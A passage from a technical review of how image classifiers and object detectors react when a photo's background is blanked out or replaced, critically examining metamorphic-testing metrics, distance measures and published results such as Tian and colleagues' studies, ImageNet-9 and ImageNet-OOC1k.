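| Correct label before | Correct label after | Preserving term | Removing term |
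|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, first | 0.9, first | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, first | 0.6, first | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.9, first | 0.3, first | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.9, first | 0.3, second | 0.17 | 0.33 |

In the last row, a third of the probability remains and the rank factor is 1 − (1 − 1/2) = 0.5, so the preserving term is 0.33 × 0.5, or 0.17.

The paper calls both terms distances and states that the preserving term should be 0 if nothing changes. The paper's formula gives 1 in that case, so the term is a similarity, and the rule that *D* must not exceed a threshold would have to be reversed. The scoring still makes sense, because a high value of either term suggests that the model relied on the object.

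The removing term has a more serious flaw. Because it multiplies the two factors, it is 0 whenever the label stays in first place, however much probability the label loses. If the tester removes the mouse and the probability of its label drops from 0.9 to 0.3 but the label stays first, the term is 0, just as it would be if the output had not changed. Under the 2021 definition, this pair satisfies the object-corrupting relation because the certainty fell.

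Both terms also leave out increases in the correct label's score. If a new background raises that score from 0.6 to 0.9, the preserving term is 1, even though the background made a difference.

The starting rank also limits the score. A label that starts in fifth place can lose at most about 0.2 in 1/*j*, so its removing term cannot exceed 0.2 even if its probability falls to zero. This has little effect on the paper's main counts, because they include only correct labels with a probability of at least 0.5, which are nearly always in first place.

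The terms for all the edits then go into a weighted average. If there are *N* types of edit and a type has *H* versions, each of those versions has the weight 1/(*H* × *N*). For the edits that keep the object, *N* is 3. Two of the types are composites with 12 versions each, so each composite has a weight of 1/36, and the third is a single grey fill with a weight of 1/3. If every composite gets 0.9 and the grey fill gets 0.3, the weighted average is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.70, whereas a plain average over the 25 images would be 0.88. The grey image has as much weight as 12 composites, so any bias caused by its blank region also enters the score with a weight of 1/3.

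The object-relevancy score is the mean of the preserving average and the removing average. If the correct label stays first after every removal, the removing average is 0, so the score cannot exceed 0.5. The study also uses 0.5 as its cut-off for a low score.

### Comparing whole lists of probabilities

The measures above use one or two probabilities from each list. General statistical distances use all of them. Let *p* and *q* be the lists for the source and follow-up images, and let *m* be their average, label by label:

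- total variation: TV = ½ × Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|
- Kullback–Leibler divergence: KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*ₖ × ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ)
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: JS = ½ × KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ × KL(*q*‖*m*)

Total variation is the amount of probability that moved from some labels to others, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on ratios, so a fall from 0.08 to 0.01 can matter more than a fall from 0.62 to 0.42. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a label's probability drops from above zero to exactly zero. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a smoothed version that never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

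The two edits of the mouse photograph show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | Edit A | Edit B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label changed | yes | no | A |
| Change in signed gap | −0.40 | +0.11 | A |
| Preserving term (1 = no loss) | 0.34 | 1 | A |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.11 | A |
| KL(source‖follow-up) | 0.095 | 0.146 | B |
| KL(follow-up‖source) | 0.101 | 0.082 | A |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.024 | 0.025 | nearly equal |

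Edit A changed the output almost twice as much as edit B when measured by total variation. By Kullback–Leibler divergence from source to follow-up, edit B changed it more, even though B didn't change the label and raised the classifier's confidence in it. This happened because the probabilities of "cup" and "lamp" fell almost to zero. Swapping the two lists in the formula reverses the order, so anyone who reports this divergence should state its direction.

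None of the three distances shows whether the output moved towards the correct label or away from it. With 1,000 labels, they also include shifts among labels that were never close to being the top answer. To test whether the background changed the answer, I would report the label and the signed gap first, with a whole-list distance as a supplement.

Total variation can also mislead a tester who compares different models, since a model can appear more sensitive to backgrounds merely because its probabilities are less extreme. Dividing all of a model's logits by a number greater than 1 makes its probabilities less extreme without changing any label. Suppose a model has two labels, and an edit reduces the gap between their logits from 8 to 4. The top label's probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.982, a total variation of 0.018. If we first divide the logits by 4, the probability falls from 0.88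 to 0.73, a total variation of 0.15, which is about eight times as large.

### Comparing boxes

For a detector, the tester must first decide which box in the new output corresponds to which box in the old one. In 2019, Tian and colleagues used the annotations for this. They matched each detected box to the annotated object with the same label and the highest IoU. After the edit, they took the new box that overlapped most with that same object. If the IoU with the object is *u* before the edit and *u*′ after it, the terms are:

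- preserving term = 1 − max(0, *u* − *u*′)/*u* if the label is the same, and 0 if it is not
- removing term = max(0, *u* − *u*′)/*u*

Suppose a detector's box for a dog has an IoU of 0.92 with the annotated box, and its new box after the image changes has an IoU of 0.67. The preserving term is 0.67/0.92, or 0.73. The detection score then uses the same weighted averages as the classifier score.

These terms leave out the box's confidence. The removing term, as written, also leaves out the label, so if the tester removes the dog and the detector marks a "cat" in exactly the same place, the term is 0, as if the dog were still there.

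Comparing each box with the annotation can also hide movement. In the earlier example, the detected box is 20 pixels to the right of a dog's annotated box, which is 100 pixels square. If the detector moves its box to 20 pixels left of the annotated one, the IoU with the annotation is still 0.67 and the preserving term is 1. But the two detected boxes are 40 pixels apart, and their IoU with each other is only 0.43.

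*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) describes MetaOD, a tool that inserts an extra object into a photograph without covering the objects already there, so only their background changes. Wang and Su treat the detector's output on the original photograph as the correct answer. They remove the inserted object's box from the output on the altered photograph, compute the mean average precision (mAP) of the remaining boxes against that answer, and count any score below 100% as an error. Requiring identical boxes would be too strict because boxes can drift slightly between runs.

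This measure is less strict than it sounds. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box can move quite far and still count as a match. Extra boxes may not lower the score either, because average precision counts boxes in order of confidence, highest first. Suppose the original output has two dogs, and the new output has the same two with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, plus a nonexistent dog at 0.6. Both real dogs are counted with perfect precision before the false one, so the average precision is still 100%. If the false dog had a confidence of 0.85, it would be counted before the second real dog and lower the average precision to 83%.

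Some detectors output only boxes above a fixed confidence. Average precision is then precision times recall, as *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) notes. The false dog then lowers the score wherever it ranks in the list, and the score is 2/3 × 1, or 67%.

*TigAug* (2025), a method for testing traffic-light detectors, also compares outputs by mAP but averages it over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Even small shifts in the boxes therefore lower the score, so requiring 100% would nearly amount to requiring identical boxes.

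A simpler alternative is to count the differences. *UAMTERS* (2026), a method for testing robot software, pairs old and new boxes using an IoU threshold of 0.5 and calls each pair a *match*. An unmatched old box is a *miss*, and an unmatched new box is a *ghost*. The method compares the outputs of two versions of a network, but the same counts work for two versions of an image. They show whether detections disappeared or new ones appeared, which a single mAP figure does not.

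### From single images to a whole test set

The simplest summary of a test set is the label flip rate, the share of images whose top label changes. Another is the fall in accuracy, the share of correct answers before the edit minus the share after it. The two can differ greatly, as they did in Li's paste-back check. Here is an invented test with 1,000 images:

| Answer before | Answer after | Images |
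|---|---|---|
| right | right | 700 |
| right | wrong | 100 |
| wrong | right | 100 |
| wrong | same wrong label | 50 |
| wrong | different wrong label | 50 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but 250 of the labels have changed, a flip rate of 25%. The 100 new errors and 100 new correct answers cancel out in the accuracy figure, and the 50 changes from one wrong label to another don't affect it.

Researchers know this problem from model updates, where a new version replaces an old one and the images stay the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from right to wrong a *negative flip* and a change from wrong to right a *positive flip*. The fall in accuracy is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. In the invented test both rates are 10%, so accuracy does not change.

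*Churn* is the share of answers that differ between two models. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that it cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, because two answers can differ only if at least one is wrong. The same limit applies when one model classifies two versions of each image, and it is 40% in the invented test. The possible range is often wide. For example, two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% may disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of the images (*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, 2024).

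In practice, too, a score can stay stable while many answers change. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) examined pruned networks, which have had many connections removed to save computation. Even when accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original, pruning reversed roughly 7–10% of the decisions to accept an answer or send it for review. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) studied a question-answering system before and after its document collection grew. On one dataset, 40 answers changed consistently. In 35 of these, neither the old nor the new answer matched the reference answer, so the change did not affect the usual score.

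Average confidence can hide changes in the same way. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tested a seal detector and found that new backgrounds lowered its confidence by only 0.031 on average, although 42 of 660 detections disappeared.

If a tester starts only with correctly classified images, as Tian's group mostly does, every flip is a negative flip, so the flip rate equals the fall in accuracy. However, the test can't reveal wrong answers that a new background would have corrected.

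Measuring a fall in accuracy also requires a baseline. Li uses two, placing the same objects on flat grey and on randomly assigned kinds of background. For cars pasted onto clouds, one group of classifiers was 12.1 points less accurate than on grey, while another group was 1.3 points more accurate than on random backgrounds. Clouds are therefore worse for classifying cars than no background, but no worse than the average alternative.

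Even a fall from a suitable baseline is hard to compare across models, since a model that is right 95% of the time has less room to fail in only one of two tests than a model that is right 70% of the time. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022) corrects for this with *relative foreground sensitivity*. The tester adds noise to the background in one test and to the object in another. If the accuracies are *a*_b and *a*_o, and their mean is *ā*, then

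RFS = (*a*_b − *a*_o) / (2 × min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*)).

The denominator is the largest gap possible with that mean, so the result lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means noise on the object did more harm. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, the gap of 0.2 is a third of the possible 0.6, so the RFS is 0.33. With 95% and 85%, the gap is only 0.1, but that is half of the possible 0.2, so the RFS is 0.5.

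### Measuring the change inside the model

A background may alter a model's internal representation of a picture without altering its answer. Many models first convert the picture into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers, from which a later step computes the label. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, compare embeddings with their *Background Sensitivity Index*:

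BSI = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

For land birds, set A contains the embeddings of the birds on land backgrounds, and set B contains those of the same birds on water. μ_A and μ_B are the average embeddings of the two sets, and σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, which measure how much the embeddings within each set differ. The index is the average shift caused by the new background, divided by a measure of the ordinary variation between pictures. If the averages are 0.5 apart and both variances are 0.02, the index is 0.5/√0.04, or 2.5. Zaazou and Thomas repeat the calculation for water birds and average the two results. For CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, the index was 30.4 before they trained it to ignore backgrounds and 2.2 afterwards.

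The scale of the index depends on how the variance is computed. For an embedding of 512 numbers, a study can either add up the variances of all the numbers or average them. Averaging makes the index √512, or about 23, times as large as adding. Values from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same method.

Every label can stay the same even when the index is high, because the later step may give no weight to the direction in which the embeddings moved. Individual labels can also flip when the index is low, because the averages stay the same if half of the birds shift one way and half the opposite way.

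## How often do classifiers change their answer when the background is blanked out?

In 2021, Tian and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that blanking out the background changed between 8.79% and 18.83% of their correct answers. The lower main figure in their 2019 study, 5.3% to 6.7%, counts something different. These two studies made the first measurements with the object-preserving and object-corrupting relations. All the classifiers they tested are convolutional networks, the kind most prone to missingness bias, so the figures describe an older generation of models.

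### Low scores in 2019

In the earlier study, Tian and colleagues ran ten classifiers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and kept the answers that had the correct label among the top five. From these they selected the answers that gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.5 but had an object-relevancy score of at most 0.5. This score combines the effects of all 38 edits. In the selected cases, the model was fairly confident but, judging by the score, had relied little on the object.

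SqueezeNet had the lowest rate, with 2,130 of 40,017 correct answers (5.3%), and ResNet-101 had the highest, with 3,171 of 47,551 (6.7%). The rates are hard to compare because the totals include answers with a probability below 0.5, which could never be selected. A model that is less often confident will therefore have a lower rate, even if the same share of its confident answers score low. SqueezeNet was by far the least accurate of the ten models, so its low rate may only mean that it was less often confident.

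Half of the score comes from removing the object, so the figure is also not a rate of changed answers. An answer can count as low-scoring even if no new background affects it. An answer with a preserving average of 0.4 and a removing average of 0.8 scores 0.6 and is not selected, although new backgrounds affected it strongly.

To check whether low scores indicate a real problem, the researchers showed five senior undergraduates 100 photographs that ResNet-152 had classified correctly and confidently, with 20 from each 0.1-wide band of scores between 0 and 0.5. Each photograph came with a LIME explanation, which marks the regions that seem to have influenced the answer. Without knowing the scores, the students rated how problematic each answer was from 0 to 100%. The researchers discarded ratings that the students were unsure about, which left 80 results. For 49 of these (61%), at least one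 student had given a rating of 50% or more.

That is a lenient standard, because if each student independently objected to only 17% of the photographs, at least one of the five would object to about 61% of them. More convincingly, the share of answers that more than three students objected to fell as the score rose, from 53.8% for scores below 0.1 to 26.3% for those between 0.2 and 0.3 and 5.6% for those between 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest scores therefore match human judgment fairly well, while those just under the cut-off seldom do. The students saw no high-scoring answers, so it is unknown how often they would have objected to those. The explanations may also share a bias with the scores, as discussed earlier.

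A second experiment tested whether the scores predict new mistakes. The researchers cut an object out of one photograph and put it in place of the object in another, making 100 such composites for each of 50 random pairs of labels. ResNet-152 failed to give the transplanted object's label for 36.0% of the composites when the researchers chose the photographs at random, and for 66.2% when they started with the photographs whose scores suggested the most dependence on the background.

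In the reverse test, a success meant that the model kept the *original* label after another object replaced the one that label describes. Choosing by score produced 1,288 successes, compared with 629 when choosing at random. The scores clearly help predict how a model will behave on composites. In the first test, though, some of this predictive power may come from the object alone, since a blurred or half-hidden cup is hard to recognise against any background.

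### Changed labels in 2021

The 2021 test is simpler. Tian and colleagues used only the black, grey and white fills described earlier, with a majority vote across the three colours. The percentages below are shares of each model's correct answers, for six of the 18 classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Broke object-preserving relation | Broke object-corrupting relation | Broke both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
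| NASNetLarge | 82.7% | 3,634 (8.79%) | 826 (2.00%) | 383 (0.93%) |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 80.4% | 3,998 (9.94%) | 686 (1.71%) | 388 (0.97%) |
| DenseNet121 | 75.0% | 4,349 (11.60%) | 278 (0.74%) | 219 (0.58%) |
| ResNet50 | 74.9% | 5,248 (14.01%) | 253 (0.68%) | 197 (0.53%) |
| VGG16 | 71.3% | 5,394 (15.14%) | 259 (0.73%) | 228 (0.64%) |
| MobileNet | 70.3% | 6,622 (18.83%) | 222 (0.63%) | 195 (0.55%) |

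The table includes the highest and lowest rates for each relation. (The paper's text gives 9.79% as the lowest rate for the object-preserving relation, but 3,634 of NASNetLarge's roughly 41,340 correct answers is 8.79%.) The average over all 18 models is about 13% of correct answers.

The paper concludes that each model made thousands of its correct classifications using irrelevant features. The last column suggests a more modest reading, since most of the answers that changed without the background seem to have needed both the object and its surroundings. If VGG16 had relied only on the background, painting over the object should not have weakened its answer. But of its 5,394 answers that changed without the background, only 228 (4%) kept their label and certainty without the object. Across the 18 models, this share ranges from 3% to 11%. The answers that changed without the background but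 held up without the object, between 195 and 388 per model, come closest to relying on the background alone.

The low rates in that column may partly reflect how extreme a model's probabilities are. Any loss of certainty satisfies the object-corrupting relation, and an answer that starts with a certainty of 0.999 can hardly become more certain.

The exact rates also depend on the fill colours. Tian and colleagues retested VGG16 with 15 colours instead of three, counting a violation when the label changed for at least eight of them. The two versions of the object-preserving test agreed on 95% of the answers, and the researchers conclude that three colours suffice. But with 15 colours, 1,467 answers became violations and only 249 ceased to be, so the rate rose from 15.1% to 18.6%. Three colours are therefore enough to find most of the affected images, but not all of them.

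Errors in the boxes are a smaller worry for the object-preserving test. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how an object's size and position affect ImageNet models, compared ImageNet's validation boxes with those from Grounding DINO, a modern detector. The average overlap (IoU) was 0.87, although it was below 0.8 for 139 of the 1,000 labels, so most boxes seem to contain roughly the right region.

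### Why the rates for several labels are higher

Tian and colleagues also tested three multi-label classifiers on COCO. The object-preserving relation failed for 34.91% of ResNet-50's correct answers, 27.26% of TResNet-L's and 24.38% of TResNet-XL's. The object-corrupting relation failed for 4.71%, 5.49% and 4.93%, respectively.

The rate is higher for these models partly because any change to the set of labels counts, so it doesn't show that they depend on the background twice as much as the ImageNet ones. If a photograph has three labels, and blanking out the background independently removes each one with a probability of 10%, the set changes in 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of cases, although each label is as stable as in a single-label test with a 10% rate. New labels can also appear. COCO's masks also remove more of the background than ImageNet's boxes do, so the edit is stronger.

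### Small objects

Tian and colleagues noticed that the images that broke a relation for most of the models often had a tiny target, such as a ball on a sports field full of players. They then sorted the answers of the most accurate model from each dataset, NASNetLarge and TResNet-XL, into 20 groups by how much of the picture the object covered. In both models, answers about smaller objects were more likely to break the relations. The researchers suspect that a model uses the background when the object is small, and they advise particular care when the object covers less than 30% of the picture.

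Their explanation is plausible, since a few white pixels are easier to identify as a golf ball when there is a golfer next to them, and a person might well use the golfer too. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, an object that covers 5% of the area has about 2,500 pixels, the equivalent of a 50-by-50 square.

But the test also changes with the size of the object. The tester blanks out 95% of the picture when the object covers 5% of it, but only 20% when the object covers 80%, so any disturbance from the blank area may be greater for small objects. To separate this effect from that of object size, one could blank out the same amount of background around large and small objects, or enlarge the small ones before testing them. The 2021 study did neither, so it shows that answers about small objects change more often in this test but doesn't explain why.

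### Do different models fail on the same images?

An image that causes trouble for every model might itself be at fault, perhaps because of a bad box or an unrecognisable object. To check this, Tian and colleagues took all the ImageNet images that broke a relation for at least one of the 18 models and counted how many models each image affected. For the object-preserving relation, 31.8% of these images affected exactly one model, and for the object-corrupting relation 43.7% did. More than half affected three models or fewer, and under 2.7% affected all 18. On COCO, 67.4% and 74.3% of the images affected only one of the three models, and under 7.8% affected all three. The researchers conclude that the models are more likely than the images to be the cause.

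The low overlap is evidence against defective photographs as the main explanation, but some of it results from how the study counts. The study tests only correct answers, so a photograph that four models classify correctly can affect at most four, however misleading its background is. Answers near the border between two labels also reduce the overlap, since a small difference between networks may decide which of them changes its label.

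The images still matter, even though the share is only 2.7%. If each of 18 models failed independently on 13% of the images, the chance that all of them failed on a given image would be 0.13¹⁸, or about one in ten million billion. Even a few images on which every model fails are far more than chance would produce, so some photographs must be harder for models in general.

The 2019 study found much more overlap between models. At least one of its ten models had a confident, low-scoring answer for 6,317 images, and all ten had one for 771 of these (12%). The 771 images make up between a quarter and a third of each model's own list, except for SqueezeNet, where they make up slightly over a third. They cover 231 labels, and the researchers suggest that later evaluations pay special attention to the most frequent ones. We should expect some difference from the 2021 result because ten models are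 more likely to all agree than 18, and because the 2019 score averages many edits instead of relying on a single change of label.

In more recent work, Li used half of a group of 40 classifiers to find the combination of objects and scenes on which they were least accurate. On new photographs, all 14 classifiers from the other half that passed the paste-back check were also less accurate on this combination than on random ones. Classifiers can therefore have trouble with the same kinds of pictures, such as airplanes in front of buildings, even when they fail on different individual pictures.

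### Do these answers distort a model's accuracy?

Tian and colleagues argue that unreliable inferences bias model evaluation, and they recommend removing them before comparing accuracies. They applied the test to wrong answers as well as correct ones, removed every image that broke the object-preserving relation and recalculated the accuracy. It rose by an average of 8.84 percentage points for the 18 ImageNet models (range 5.73 to 12.31) and by 13.79 to 26.95 points for the three COCO models. Removing the images that broke the object-corrupting relation raised ImageNet accuracy by only 1.31 points on average, because there were far fewer of them.

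One can work out from the published percentages what happened to VGG16 (rounded to the nearest ten images):

| VGG16 | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 35,630 | 14,370 | 71.3% |
| Broke object-preserving relation | 5,390 | 7,730 | 41.1% |
| Remaining images | 30,240 | 6,640 | 82.0% |

The test removed 54% of VGG16's wrong answers but only 15% of its right ones. For NASNetLarge, it removed 43% of the wrong answers and 9% of the right ones. Accuracy therefore had to rise, but at least two reasons for this don't involve relying too much on the background.

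First, a wrong answer's score tends to be closer to the runner-up's than a right answer's is, so wrong answers change more easily. The procedure therefore removes hard images, whatever made them hard. Accuracy would probably also rise if someone removed the images whose label changes after a slight blur, or simply those with the lowest certainty.

Applying the relation to wrong answers is also a problem. For example, a model may answer "keyboard" when the annotated object is a computer mouse, because there is a keyboard beside it. A good model should change that answer when the tester blanks out everything except the mouse, but the test counts the change as a violation. Removing the violation then removes one of the model's errors.

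The paper supports its claim with a significance test, which gives a p-value of 0.0000038. This is 1 in 2¹⁸, the probability that 18 fair coins all come up heads, because accuracy rose for all 18 models. The test shows that the rise is consistent across models, but it doesn't show why accuracy rose. A better control, which the study lacks, would match each removed image with a stable one on which the model was equally certain, and remove the stable images instead. If accuracy rose just as much, low certainty would explain the result.

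The removal also changes the ranking of the models less than one might expect, and the nine most accurate stay in the same order. Most of the movement is lower in the ranking, where it tends to favour the less stable models. MobileNet had the highest violation rate and the lowest original accuracy of the 18. The procedure removes about 31% of its images, more than for VGG16 (26%) or NASNetLarge (15%), and MobileNet then overtakes VGG16, VGG19 and MobileNetV2. The comparison is hardly fairer, because each model now has its own test set, without many of the images that were difficult for it. Reporting the violation rate next to the ordinary accuracy would avoid this problem.

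### Newer models

There seems to be no replication of either study on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent equivalent is the object-only test by Bersch and colleagues, whose 35 models include vision transformers and newer convolutional networks, though none from after 2023. The models lost 12–16 points of accuracy on neutral fills, net of any wrong answers that became right. If a model is right 80% of the time and loses 14 points, at least 17.5% of its correct answers have become wrong, which is near the top of the range from 2021. However, the masks also removed the background inside the box, making the edit stronger, so the figures do not show that newer models are less stable.

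A classifier can stay accurate when the background is blanked out. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, tested a small convolutional network, ResNet18, on one of the dataset's tasks, called Almond. The network, trained on the original pictures, was about as accurate with a uniform blue background as with the original one, but only about 14% accurate when the object was missing. Unlike in ImageNet, the background in this task contained no useful information for the network to learn.

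## What happens when the background is replaced by another scene?

Replacing the background with another scene removes context, as blanking it out does, but also gives the classifier new evidence that may point to a wrong label. In the main tests of this kind, classifiers lose about 6 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on average, depending on which scenes the researchers compare. Individual results vary widely around these averages. Li's classifiers recognised dogs about equally well on eight kinds of background, but were 51 points less accurate on airplanes in front of buildings than on the same airplanes against plain grey.

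### Backgrounds from the same class and from other classes

Xiao and colleagues built the best-known early test, ImageNet-9, in 2020. They grouped 370 ImageNet labels into nine broad classes and prepared several versions of each test picture, with 450 pictures per class. They used a program called GrabCut to cut the objects out of their backgrounds, and removed the worst cut-outs by hand. Two of the versions are the same-class and random-class composites described earlier.

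The gap in accuracy between these two versions mainly reflects the class of the background. Three of the networks they tested show how much it can vary:

| Network | Trained on | Original pictures | Same-class background | Random-class background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 (small) | all of ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50 | all of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
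| ResNet-50 | the nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost 13.9 points of accuracy when objects were moved to backgrounds from the same class, and only 6.0 more when the backgrounds came from random classes. A tester who compared only the original images with the images with random-class backgrounds would have measured a 19.9-point drop and might have attributed all of it to misleading backgrounds.

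The ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes ended at nearly the same accuracy, but most of its drop in accuracy came from the class of the background. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Finer training labels reduced the gap by at most 2.3 points, and more training images hardly reduced it.

They also estimated what share of pictures a network can classify correctly only with the help of the original background. A network trained on a smaller set of 5,045 pictures per class classified about 35% of pictures correctly in their original version but incorrectly on a random background. This estimate is probably too high, because a random background can also mislead the network, and pasting can damage the object.

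The share also depends on how the model was trained. The ResNet-50 in the last row of the table lost a net 20.7 percentage points of accuracy between the original and random versions. It was wrong on 3.7% of the originals, so at most 3.7% of the pictures could have changed from wrong to right, and between 20.7% and 24.4% must have changed from right to wrong.

### The worst background for each object

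Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst backgrounds, with the 87.5% success rate mentioned earlier, and found that some backgrounds caused errors on many objects. The most effective background from an insect picture made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, and 66.6% of non-insect objects were classified as insects on at least one such background.

A search through many backgrounds can often succeed even if most of them are harmless. Suppose each background had a 1% chance of fooling the network on a given object, independently of the others. A search through 200 backgrounds would then have a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of finding at least one that worked. The worst-case figure is useful to someone who expects an attacker to choose the scene, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error.

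ImageNet-9 is still used, although strong models score so high on it that it shows little difference between them. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.9% accuracy on the random-class version for a large CLIP model, which classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". *LeVLJEPA* (2026) introduces a method for training such image-and-text models and uses ImageNet-9 to compare it with older methods. The model trained with the new method was the most accurate on the original pictures and on both kinds of composite, and it lost the least accuracy when the background changed.

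### Ordering scenes by how well they fit

Random backgrounds mix likely scenes with unlikely ones, so the average result does not show whether a model fails on a fish in a river or only on a fish in an office. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022) addressed this in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* by ordering scenes according to how closely their contents relate to those of the original picture.

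The researchers used scene-recognition software to list the things in each picture, and then computed how often one thing accompanies another. Suppose 400 pictures contain sky, 250 contain a tree, and 200 contain both. The link from "sky" to "tree" then has a strength of 200/400, or 0.5, and the link from "tree" to "sky" has a strength of 200/250, or 0.8. For a photograph with only sky and a tree, these links lead to scenes with earth, field roads or gardens, and from there to more distantly related scenes. The researchers left out any scene that already contained the kind of object they were going to paste in.

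Researchers tested 250 models trained on ImageNet-9, using 20,000 background pictures. For each model, they drew a grid, ordered by distance, showing how much the model's highest probability differs between any two scenes. Three specialists used the grids to rate each model as stable, borderline or unstable. A program trained on these ratings matched the majority rating for 79.7% of the models left out of its training, compared with 64.4% for worst-case accuracy alone.

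The program therefore imitates the specialists fairly well, though the specialists agreed only moderately with one another. A grid based on a model's final output can miss a change of label, as can the confidence deviation described earlier.

### A distance computed from classifier weights

The most detailed measurements of how accuracy depends on distance come from Bersch and colleagues, who published the ImageNet-OOC1k benchmark in November 2026. They calculate distance from the classifiers' own weights. The last step of a classifier has one list of weights for each label. To get a label's score, it multiplies each number in the image's embedding by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. Two labels with similar weights therefore get high scores from similar images.

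The researchers measured the distance between two labels as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the labels' lists of weights. Suppose each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) for "dog", (4, 3) for "wolf" and (4, −3) for "television". Treated as a vector, each list has length 5. The cosine for dog and wolf is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5), or 0.96, so their distance is 0.04. For dog and television it is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3)/25, or 0, so their distance is 1. The researchers computed these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them.

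Each background in the benchmark has the label of the object erased from it. A composite's distance is the distance between that label and the new object's label. A hen pasted into a scene that once contained another bird is a close pairing, while a television pasted there would be a distant one. The distance therefore describes the scene only indirectly.

For the main test, the researchers pasted objects with 918 labels into 260 backgrounds, which gave 953,862 composites. They ranked the labels for each background from nearest to most distant and ran 35 models on the composites. All 35 became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 most distant, before the adjustments discussed earlier. The drop ranged from about 9 to 19 points across the models.

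Accuracy declines gradually over most of the range. An increase of 100 ranks multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.963, which would lower an accuracy of 60% to 59%. A straight line fitted to the results falls about 9 points over the whole range for a typical model. The average fall between the two ends is clearly larger, so the curve must be steeper near at least one end.

The distance was calculated using the weights of eight of the 35 models, which could have made the result circular, but the other models declined too. The average fall was 15.4 points for those eight, 17.2 for other models from the ResNet and EfficientNet families, and 13.3 for models from unrelated families.

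The backgrounds also influence the models when the object has been erased. As mentioned at the start, the models' first answer was the erased object's label for an average of 13.3% of the empty scenes. The best of the 35 models had that label among their first five answers for about 40% of the scenes. Some of the other answers, such as "seashore" for a coast or "valley" for mountains, correctly describe what is left in the picture. These answers count as errors, but they show which background labels can compete with the label of a pasted object.

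### When distance has another meaning

It would be natural to conclude that the stranger a scene is for an object, the less accurate the models become. Bersch and colleagues tested this by keeping the composites and the models' answers and changing only the definition of distance:

| Distance between labels based on | Average accuracy from nearest to most distant |
|---|---|
| Weights of ten ImageNet classifiers | falls by 14.5 points |
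| Weights of new last layers trained on three other networks | falls by 12.0 points |
| Similarity between example photographs | falls, then rises to about 2 points above the start |
| CLIP's comparison of the label names | falls, then rises above the start |
| Number of steps between the labels in WordNet | falls, then rises |

The networks in the second row learned from unlabeled images, but the researchers used ImageNet labels to train the new last layers. So a steady decline appears only when the distance reflects how classifiers tell labels apart.

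The explanation may lie in how a classifier computes its scores. If two labels have similar weights, scenery that raises the score of one tends to raise the other. Water from a photo of a goose may therefore help a classifier recognise a duck. As the weights become less similar, the same scenery gives more support to rival labels. WordNet, by contrast, arranges nouns by meaning, so a pelican and a fishing boat are far apart even though both belong on water. If this explanation is right, the benchmark measures competition between labels, which need not match a person's sense of what looks out of place. The researchers have not compared their distance with human judgments.

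### Backgrounds that reverse the trend

The decline is also an average over backgrounds. For each of the 260 backgrounds, Bersch and colleagues computed the rank correlation between distance and accuracy, which is negative if accuracy tends to fall with distance. The correlation was −0.5 or lower for 129 backgrounds, weakly negative or zero for 55, weakly positive for 51, and above 0.5 for 25. So accuracy tended to rise with distance for 76 backgrounds, or 29%.

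Most of the backgrounds with a strong decline show nature, while those with a weak or reversed trend more often show rooms, streets and other man-made surroundings. The researchers suggest that a forest creates stronger expectations about what belongs in it than a room does, but they have not tested this.

Another possible explanation is that some objects are easier to recognise than others. Every background is paired with the same 918 labels, but their order by distance differs. Animals are probably among the most distant labels for scenes that once contained furniture or tools, and artefacts among the most distant for scenes that once contained animals. If classifiers recognise the animal cut-outs more easily, accuracy will rise with distance for the first kind of scene and fall for the second, even if the scene itself has no effect. The correlations for individual backgrounds do not correct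 for the difficulty of the cut-outs, although the overall trend remains after such a correction.

### Does the model still find the object?

A wrong answer could mean that the classifier never detected the object, or that it detected the object but chose another label. Bersch and colleagues examined this in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, by applying the network's last step separately to each of a picture's 196 patches. This shows which label each patch would support on its own.

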